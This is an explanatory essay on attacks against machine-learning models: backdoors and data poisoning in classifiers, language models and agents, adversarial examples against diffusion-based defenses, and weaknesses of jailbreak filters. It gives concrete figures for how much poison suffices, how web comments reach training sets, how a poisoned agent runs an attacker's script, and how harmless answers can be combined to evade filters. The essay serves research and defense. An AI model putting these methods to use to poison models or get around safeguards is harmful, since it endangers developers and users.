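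A backdoor is harder to notice. It ties a trigger, which is a mark of the attacker's choosing, to a response the attacker wants, and leaves other behavior almost unchanged. Suppose each point in the toy example also has a number m, which is 1 if the point carries the mark and 0 otherwise. The classifier becomes

p(red) = 1/(1 + e^(−(4h + wm)))

All the clean points have m = 0, so the weight w doesn't affect their predictions. The attacker adds 20 marked points around (2, 0) and labels them blue, and training fits these points by lowering w. At w = −16, the model gives a marked point at (2, 0) a 0.03 percent probability of being red, while an unmarked point there still gets 99.97 percent. Adding a million more clean points would do little to weaken the backdoor, because none of them carries the mark.

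In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted backdoors like this in neural networks. They imagined a customer who pays someone else to train a classifier, or downloads a finished one, and checks its accuracy on test data before using it. They first attacked a handwritten-digit classifier with an error rate of 0.5 percent. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in ordinary digits. They tried all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. The network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9 percent of marked digits, and its error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The attack still worked when marked images were only 10 percent of the training data.

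A second network sorted US traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The triggers were a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. With a trigger present, the network misclassified over 90 percent of stop signs as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1 and 90.2 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for a network trained on clean data. The researchers stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network labeled it a speed limit with 95 percent confidence.

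They then retrained the last layers of a backdoored network on clean Swedish signs, as a customer might. The new network correctly classified 74.9 percent of clean signs but only 61.6 percent of signs with the trigger. In a network without the backdoor, the trigger lowered accuracy only from 72.7 to 70.2 percent, so the backdoor had partly survived retraining. The attacker could strengthen it beforehand by amplifying the neurons that responded to the trigger. A tenfold increase lowered accuracy to 49.7 percent on signs with the trigger and by 3.6 points on clean signs.

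Gu and colleagues gave their attacker control of the whole training process. Someone who can only post text or pictures online has much less influence.

### Getting text into the training data

Developers gather most of a language model's training text from the open web, so an outsider may be able to add to it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment posted under a web page would end up in a training set. Comments appeared on 3.4 percent of about 182,000 crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9 percent of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 percent of the resulting documents passed the quality filters of one open dataset. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13 percent.

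At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The estimate is rough because the researchers posted nothing on live sites, many of which may block automated comments, and because other developers may filter differently. Planted advertisements did not work because crawlers don't save their text.

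### A nearly constant number of documents

Larger models train on more text. If an attacker had to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1 percent, poisoning would become harder as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and runs with different amounts of clean text.

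Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They measured this by perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability of a token. At a perplexity of 50, the typical token has a probability of one in 50. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

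With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the smaller share of poisoned data.

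They found the same pattern in fine-tuning and with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. In one fine-tuning test, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

The result covers a 22-fold range of model sizes and a few simple responses. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, survive realistic safety training. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) summarizes earlier experiments in which some did survive when 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the pretraining data was poisoned.

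### A harmful action after clean training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous response: a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's address. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1 percent poison, and then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The later training used only clean data, in three stages: sample answers, preferences between answers (for safety), and practice on tasks that a program could check.

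One trigger was a rare string of punctuation marks, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur in an ordinary request. After all the training, the researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at each of about 1,000 prompts per trigger. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one attempt contained the command.

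| Parameters | File path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The agents never gave the command on ordinary test prompts, and they matched clean models on capability tests. Allowing 32 attempts makes the rates look high. By the repeated-sampling formula, a rate of 92.7 percent corresponds to an average of at least 8 percent per attempt, and a rate of 10.5 percent to at least 0.35 percent. The two triggers also appeared in different kinds of requests, so the trigger alone may not explain the gap between the columns.

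The wording of the poison made a large difference. Some documents described the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. Others were imitation conversations in which an assistant gave the command. For the file-path trigger and the largest model, prose led to the 92.7 percent in the table and conversations to only 3.2 percent. Hu and colleagues suggest that prose instills a belief that later training doesn't correct, while clean conversations overwrite a pattern learned from poisoned ones. An ordinary classifier doesn't have this weakness, because it learns from labeled examples and can't learn a rule from a description of it.

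This attack took far more poison than the gibberish one. In the paper, 0.0005 percent corresponds to 2,500 documents, so 0.1 percent would be about 500,000. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest model gave the command for only 1.4 percent of rare-string prompts. Those documents contained about as many tokens as the 250 that Souly and colleagues used. All three models trained on the same amount of clean text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the number of documents an attack needs stays constant as training data grow. The experiment also isn't fully independent of Souly and colleagues' work, because Carlini and Rando coauthored both papers.

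Graf and colleagues studied a milder attack, which makes models favor one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and found the opposite trend with model size. With 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, the preference rose by about 19 percentage points in both their smallest model (65 million parameters) and their largest (1.3 billion). After clean instruction training, 7.4 points remained in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest. Clean training may weaken a general preference more than a rule about a rare situation, but the two studies differ in too many ways to settle this.

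### Turning dogs into cats

An attacker can also poison the training data for an everyday word. For instance, *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) made image generators draw a cat when users asked for a dog. These generators train on hundreds of millions of pictures, but only a small share relate to any one word. In a large public dataset, "dog" appears in about 0.1 percent of captions, and over 92 percent of the nouns each appear in less than 0.04 percent.

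A crude version of the attack pairs pictures of cats with captions about dogs. It needed 500 to 1,000 pairs, and a program that compares pictures with captions caught 89 percent of them. Nightshade instead starts with a real picture of a dog, x, and searches for a small change δ that minimizes

D(F(x + δ), F(xᵃ))

where xᵃ is a picture of a cat, F turns a picture into the model's internal representation, and D is the distance between two representations. People still see a dog, but the model learns from something close to a cat. The poisoned picture works like an adversarial example, and Shan and colleagues took the idea from attacks on classifiers.

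About 50 such pictures gave a success rate of 70 to 80 percent, and 200 gave more than 84 percent. The damage spread to related words such as "puppy". When the researchers poisoned 250 words in one model with 100 pictures each, the pictures it generated got noticeably worse even for words they hadn't targeted.

For a model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed grew in proportion to the clean data, and averaged 2 percent of the clean pictures related to the word. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that the number stayed constant. The marked points in the toy example suggest that the results differ because clean pictures of dogs contradict the poison, whereas clean text that lacks a rare trigger doesn't teach the model any other response to it.

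Most of the tests updated an already trained model with 100,000 new pictures. If "dog" appears in 0.1 percent of captions, about 100 of those pictures would have "dog" in their captions, and 100 poisoned pictures would match that number. Poison may therefore have more influence in a small update than the size of the original training set suggests.

The effect can persist in a trained model. One model that Shan and colleagues poisoned with 500 pictures still failed 84 percent of the time after further training on 200,000 clean ones. But developers now have ways to clean pictures before training, which weakens Nightshade's intended use as a deterrent against taking artists' work without permission. *LightShed*, a method from Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), learns from public examples what the alterations look like and removes them. The University of Cambridge reports that LightShed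 detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98 percent accuracy. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) finds that ordinary image-editing models can remove many kinds of protective alteration when given a simple text prompt. An attacker who keeps the method secret gives defenders no examples to learn from, although general-purpose editing may still remove the alterations.

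### How much carries over from classifiers

The gibberish and command backdoors work much as the BadNets did, partly because the researchers chose responses that resemble labels, in that a program can check whether the model produced them. A harder test would be a coding assistant that puts a different subtle flaw into each program it edits. Hu and colleagues do not settle whether poisoning can durably plant such behavior, and testers would also have to define what counts as a flaw. The evidence that this is an old problem is therefore strongest for fixed responses.

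The amount of poison needed doesn't clearly separate the two kinds of model either. Shan and colleagues say that backdoors in classifiers usually require poisoning more than 5 percent of the training data, far above the shares that worked on language models. But the same number of poisoned examples is a smaller share of a larger dataset, and the marked points show that extra clean data can have little effect on a classifier's backdoor too. Whether the clean data contradict the poison may matter more than whether the model generates text.

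An attack's success is harder to measure when training has several stages. Hu and colleagues' attack looked weak after pretraining because the models hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation with an agent, and it became visible only after the first stage of clean training. The Swedish sign classifier is an early case of a backdoor surviving retraining, but the customer's retraining weakened that backdoor rather than revealing it.

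Searching for triggers is harder to adapt to language models. Neural Cleanse, a defense that Wang and colleagues published in 2019, goes through a classifier's labels and looks for the smallest mark that makes the classifier give each label to almost any input. An unusually small mark suggests a backdoor. A classifier of the ten digits requires ten searches. A language model has no short list of responses to try, and its trigger may be a phrase, which is harder to find by gradient than a patch of pixels. Even if a search succeeds, the trigger it finds might be only an ordinary file path.

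Anyone who asks a model poisoned with Nightshade for a dog can see the damage, but the poisoned pictures are hard to find in the training data. Shan and colleagues tried removing pictures with unusually high loss. This caught 47 percent of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the clean ones. Of 300 poisoned pictures, 159 remained, more than enough for the attack to work.

A filter can still make poisoning harder. If 250 documents have to get through and the filter catches 99 percent, the attacker has to plant 25,000. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text of a page, and comparing saved copies of the page over time to spot new comments. They also found that having a model rewrite the training text removed gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of the planted opinions.

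Defenses outside the model don't depend on finding the poison. To use the rare-string trigger, an attacker must put text where the agent will read it, as in indirect prompt injection. The file-path trigger doesn't need this access, and removing such paths from requests would make the agent less useful. But both triggers lead to the same command, so Hu and colleagues recommend restricting what an agent may run and asking a person to confirm risky commands.

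## Combining the two kinds of model

A safeguard outside the model can be a limit on what an agent may run, but it is often a second model of the other kind. For example, a developer may put a classifier around a generator to block harmful requests and answers. Researchers have also built classifiers out of generative models. Both combinations help to test the three views. If learning a distribution changes how a model can be attacked, a classifier built from a generative model should respond differently to attacks than an ordinary classifier on the same task. And if adding a filter makes blocking harmful output a classification problem, the filter should have a classifier's weaknesses.

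### Why a distribution might help

A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, and picks the class y with the largest p(x|y)p(y). It has to model the whole image, whereas an ordinary classifier can rely on any feature that separated the classes in training. A slightly altered image of a cat still has nearly all the pixels of a cat, so it should be improbable as a dog. If the alteration resembles nothing in the training data, the image should be improbable as a cat too, and a program could reject it.

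In the toy example, only the second of these hopes is met, and only partly. The mixture gives the same line as logistic regression, so moving a red point from (0.5, 0) to (−0.1, 0) still changes the answer. The moved point isn't suspicious, because about 16 percent of genuine blue points lie at least as far from the blue center. An alarm for low density would catch the absurd point at (0.5, 40), but the attacker doesn't need a point that far away to change the answer.

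The idea can work only if the classes are far apart compared with the changes an attacker is allowed to make, so that the inputs between them are improbable under both classes. This is plausible for photographs, since people still see a cat after every pixel has changed by 3 percent. But the classification of such improbable inputs depends on the ratio of two very small probabilities, in a region where the model had no training data.

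### An early test

In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) built generative classifiers from variational autoencoders, a kind of autoencoder whose code is partly random. They used only the airplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, because two of their fully generative models labeled fewer than half of the unaltered pictures in the full set correctly. They also used a set of handwritten digits.

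Their best model labeled 83.9 percent of the airplanes and frogs correctly when a standard gradient attack could shift each pixel value by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. On digits, with shifts of up to 0.3, it labeled 30.8 percent correctly under the same attack but only 5.0 percent under another. The generative versions generally did better than comparable ordinary classifiers, and fooling them took larger changes. To handle all ten classes of photographs, the researchers fed the generative model features from an ordinary classifier, which raised its accuracy on unaltered pictures to about 90 percent. They did not claim that their models would resist every attack.

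*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) presents an attack designed for each of thirteen published defenses, including this one. In the defense's original evaluation, even attacks that could shift every pixel of a digit by 0.5, enough to turn the whole image gray, had not reduced accuracy to zero, so the attacks were probably flawed. The classifier also drew random codes, which made it mislabel the same unaltered picture 5 to 10 percent of the time. An attacker could resubmit a picture until that happened.

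The classifier's score for each class combined four terms. Only one differed much between classes, the term from a network that predicted the label from the code. How well the model could rebuild the picture hardly affected the answer. By attacking the label term alone, the researchers cut accuracy below 5 percent on digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.3, and on the ten-class photographs, with changes of up to 8/255. They also got past the detector meant to reject suspicious inputs, every time on photographs and with 90 percent probability on digits.

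This is stronger evidence against the defense than against the theory behind it. If the probability of the picture barely influenced the answer, the experiment mostly tested an ordinary classifier with added components. On the photographs, the simplest successful attack exploited the features taken from an ordinary classifier.

### Unfamiliar pictures with high likelihood

Rejecting improbable inputs can also fail, because a generative model may assign high likelihood to images unlike those it was trained on. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) found that models trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle photographs, assigned higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to their own training images.

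A picture's likelihood is a density, and samples may rarely fall near a point of high density. Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture came independently from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The picture with the highest density would have every number at its average, making it a flat gray square. Its density would be about 10^667 times that of a typical sample, but samples would almost never resemble it. Pictures of house numbers vary less than photographs of animals and vehicles, so they lie partway toward the gray square. Nalisnick and colleagues give roughly this explanation.

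Li and colleagues acknowledge the finding in a footnote and suggest also rejecting inputs that are too probable. That would reject the gray square, but an attacker who knows both thresholds can look for an input whose probability falls between them.

### Diffusion models as classifiers

Diffusion models describe photographs much better than those autoencoders did, which makes them a fairer test. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, added noise to a picture and had a diffusion model estimate the noise once for each class, at many noise levels. If E_y(x) is the weighted average error for picture x when the model receives y as the class, then

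p(y|x) = exp(−E_y(x)) / Σₖ exp(−Eₖ(x))

The predicted label is the class with the smallest error. The prediction depends on the learned distribution because no separate network predicts the label.

They also tried adding a step before classification that nudges the picture toward higher overall probability, changing no pixel value by more than 8/255. The table gives accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 pictures. In the second column of figures, the attacker can change each value by at most 8/255. In the third, the square root of the summed squared changes can be at most 0.5. In the last, the attacker slightly displaces pixels instead of recoloring them. Adversarial training means training on altered pictures, and the version here also used pictures generated by a diffusion model.

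| Defense | Unaltered | Each value | Total change | Displaced pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 2.9% |
| Earlier generative classifier (JEM) | 92.9% | 8.2% | 26.4% | 0.1% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% | 93.6% |
| Preparatory step, then an ordinary classifier | 87.9% | 71.7% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| Preparatory step, then the diffusion classifier | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 89.5% |

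The diffusion classifier did far better than older generative classifiers, two of which scored zero under every attack. But when attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, it got only 35.9 percent right, about half the figure for adversarial training. Adding the preparatory step more than doubled that score. The step worked nearly as well in front of an ordinary classifier, so most of the final score comes from changing the picture first rather than from classifying by Bayes' rule. With the step, the diffusion classifier got about 24 more of the 512 pictures right than adversarial training did.

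Chen and colleagues also calculated that an optimal diffusion model would classify every altered picture correctly, and concluded that accurate densities make classification robust. But their optimal model minimizes its error on the test pictures as well as the training pictures, so it effectively contains the original of every picture the attacker alters, and an altered picture is still closest to its own original. The calculation therefore doesn't show how a model would do on pictures it has never encountered.

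The results in the last column are also somewhat suspect, because the diffusion classifier had exactly the same accuracy with and without the attack. It may be very robust to displaced pixels, or the attack may not have worked on this kind of model.

Computing exact gradients through the preparatory step takes so much memory that the researchers could do it only when the step made one adjustment to the picture instead of the usual five. With one adjustment, the exact attack left 69.5 percent accuracy and the approximate attack left 69.9 percent. The researchers concluded that the approximation was good enough for the full version, which is reasonable, but they could not check it against exact gradients with all five adjustments.

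Another obstacle is the amount of computation needed. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a competing defense, estimates that classifying a picture this way takes several hundred times as much as its own method.

### Cleaning the picture first

Another approach, diffusion purification, takes less computation. It keeps the ordinary classifier and uses the diffusion model only to clean the input. A program adds enough noise to mask the attacker's changes, has the diffusion model remove the noise, and classifies the result. If the diffusion model returns only natural-looking pictures, the attacker's changes should disappear.

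The reported robustness of this defense has fallen with each better test. The best-known version, DiffPure, was first reported to have 71.3 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255. Chen and colleagues lowered this to 44.5 percent by using exact gradients. They observed that purification never turned the altered picture into a different object, but some of the attacker's changes survived it and still fooled the classifier.

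In *DiffBreak* (2024, revised February 2026), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu found errors in how all the earlier tests had computed gradients. They also objected to judging an attack by a single cleaning. Because the added noise is random, a picture that fools the classifier after 20 percent of cleanings will usually fail a single test, but it has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten submissions. When the researchers corrected both problems, robustness fell below 17.2 percent.

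Their theoretical point, which bears more directly on the three views, is that an attacker can make the diffusion model itself produce pictures the classifier gets wrong. The diffusion model is a neural network, and a gradient attack passes through it on the way to the classifier. The claim that the diffusion model's output always follows the natural distribution assumes that nobody is attacking it.

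Cleaning a picture many times and taking a majority vote helps, because the vote is still correct if the picture fools the classifier after only a fifth of the cleanings. Kassis and colleagues defeated the vote with smooth changes spread over neighboring pixels, which reduced robustness to about zero. Their attack had to keep the picture looking similar rather than stay within the 8/255 limit, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the others. *TARO* (2026) repeated the attack on two standard purifiers and got 0.0 percent for both. It claims that its own purifier holds up much better, but this claim calls for the usual caution about new defenses.

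Some of the original robustness seems to have come from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested the purifiers against an attacker who knew the random draws, and concluded that the purifiers mostly evade attacks and do little to remove the harmful changes. The survey *Generative Models for Security* (2021) points out that adversarial examples made by a generative model may also pass through a purifier, since they contain no added disturbance to remove.

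An attacker's knowledge of the defense matters just as much when the target is an agent reading web pages. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested low-compute ways of cleaning page images on 60 pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0 percent against an attacker who didn't know about the defense and 8.3 percent against one who did.

### What can be proved

A mathematical guarantee would end this cycle of claims and corrections for changes below a certain size. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, first proved that small changes to a picture can have only a limited effect on a diffusion classifier's answer. The direct proof gives a weak guarantee, which covers an average total change of only 0.156.

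To do better, they used randomized smoothing, the technique of taking a vote over many noisy copies of a picture. Let σ be the amount of noise, p_A a lower bound on the winning class's share of votes, and p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's share. No change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64.

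The method certified correct answers for 82.2 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures at a total change of 0.25, for 70.7 percent at 0.5 and for 54.5 percent at 0.75. These changes are small. A total of 0.5, spread evenly over the picture, shifts each value by about 2.3 steps out of 255, whereas shifting every value by 8 steps gives a total of 1.74. The guarantee comes from the voting, which works with any classifier. The new method certified 4 to 6 percentage points more than the best earlier one, which used a diffusion model to remove the noise and then an ordinary classifier. Learning a distribution helps here mainly because such a model handles noisy pictures well.

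So a learned distribution doesn't bring robustness by itself. The diffusion classifier is clearly better than an undefended network, and its advantage on unfamiliar kinds of attack may be real. But gradient attacks work on it much as they do on any network, which supports the view that this is an old problem. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the models that compete on the field's standard benchmark still depend on adversarial training, with diffusion models generating extra training images. The paper also reports gains from training the classifier to match a diffusion model's internal representations.

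### A filter around a generator

In the second combination, the classifier protects the generator by filtering its prompts or answers. Testers can measure the boundary between what the filter blocks and what it lets through, whereas a rule against harmful output sets no measurable boundary.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is the best-documented example. The developers write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not discuss. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model then writes many example requests and answers of both kinds, and other programs translate them and rephrase them in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers train two filters on the results. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.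 The second filter therefore covers the whole answer, whereas refusal training mainly affects the opening words.

In an automated test, 86 percent of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts succeeded against the model without the filters, and 4.4 percent succeeded with them. The filters raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7 percent.

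In more than 3,000 hours of attacks on an earlier version, none of the 183 participants found one jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But that version refused far too many harmless requests to be usable, and the low refusal rate comes from a different system than the one they attacked. Anthropic then ran a week-long public challenge on an improved version in February 2025. Four of the 339 participants got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

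*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changes the design in three ways. The answer filter now also reads the question, because an answer can look innocent without it. A filter that needs little compute checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. Some of the checking uses linear probes, simple classifiers that take the generator's internal activity as input. Such a probe is like the line in the toy example, but in thousands of dimensions. It can detect harmful requests even after a jailbreak, because the model's internal activity often still indicates that the request is harmful. Together these changes cut the computation to a fortieth of what a single large filter that reads the whole exchange would need. The system refused 0.05 percent of real traffic, and Anthropic reports strong resistance to universal jailbreaks over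 1,700 hours of testing.

All these figures come from the company that sells the model. Rando and colleagues, two of whom work there, note that the first tests of some language-model defenses overestimated their robustness, and they include filters in the same group of defenses. The public challenge is the best evidence that the company's tests did not make this error, because it gave outsiders a reason to break the filters.

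### Weaknesses a filter brings with it

A filter scores each exchange and blocks those above a threshold, so its owner has to trade missed attacks against wrongful refusals. Suppose the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered at 0 for harmless exchanges and 4 for harmful ones. A threshold that blocks 0.05 percent of harmless exchanges misses 24 percent of harmful ones. Raising the threshold to block only 0.01 percent of harmless exchanges increases the misses to 39 percent.

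If an attacker finds wording that lowers a harmful exchange's score by one point, the share of such exchanges that the filter misses at the first threshold rises from 24 to 61 percent. This is an ordinary adversarial example against a classifier, so everything that helps attack other classifiers helps here too. The attacker can look for gaps in the filter's training data, prepare an attack on an imitation of the filter, or keep trying until the filter makes one of its usual mistakes. An attacker who can tamper with the training data can also plant a backdoor in the filter.

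Even a very low refusal rate can mean that nearly all refusals are wrong, because attacks are rare. A filter that blocks 0.05 percent of 10 million conversations blocks 5,000. If 100 of the 10 million are attacks and the filter stops 95 of them, 98 percent of the blocked conversations are innocent. The service's owner therefore can't treat everyone who triggers the filter as an attacker, which makes it harder to close attackers' accounts after a few attempts.

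An output filter constrains a jailbreaker more than an image classifier constrains most of its attackers. The answer has to get past the filter and still contain the forbidden information in a form the attacker can use. Unlike a spammer, who writes the text being filtered, the jailbreaker has to get the generator to disguise the answer. The filter therefore partly restores the natural limit on the attacker that Rando and colleagues find missing from jailbreaks.

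The filter also doesn't change the generator, so it offers no protection once people can download the model and run it without the filter. That fits the view that the surrounding system matters most, since the protection is part of the service rather than the model.

### Harmless answers that add up

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter of this kind can be complete. One of their arguments is that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether running it will cause harm. Since a language model can write programs and encode text in countless ways, no filter can correctly judge the meaning of every output. This argument alone doesn't rule out a filter that blocks whatever it can't interpret. Such a filter would make mistakes only by blocking safe outputs, though these may include a lot of legitimate code.

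Their other argument would apply even to a filter that judged every answer perfectly. A person can ask several questions and combine answers that are each harmless into something harmful. As an artificial example, suppose s is a secret number and r a random number, both from 0 to 9,999. One answer gives r, and another gives the last four digits of s + r. Each answer is equally likely to be any number in the range, so neither reveals anything about s on its own, and a filter that checks one answer at a time has nothing to detect. But anyone who has both answers can subtract to get s.

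Real knowledge is rarely so easy to split up. The attacker has to know which questions to ask and how to put the answers together, and people who can do that may need less help. Classifiers have a version of this problem too, since the attacker in the toy example located the classifier's line from a series of labels that were each harmless. The problem is much more serious with a generative model because its answers can be about almost anything.

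In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (2024), Glukhov and colleagues propose measuring how much a user learns about a forbidden subject across all their questions and limiting the total. Suppose an attacker starts with 1,024 equally likely possibilities, and each innocent yes-or-no answer rules out half of those remaining. Ten answers are enough to identify the right one. A limit of three such answers per user would leave 128 possibilities, but a student with the same ten questions would also get only three answers. Glukhov and colleagues show that, in general, a stricter limit on what can leak makes the model less useful to honest users.

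Reading the question and answer together, as Anthropic's later filter does, helps detect harm spread across a single exchange. A service could extend this to everything a user asks over several months, but that would further reduce the user's privacy. It would still have no record of what the same person had asked under another name or learned from another company's model.
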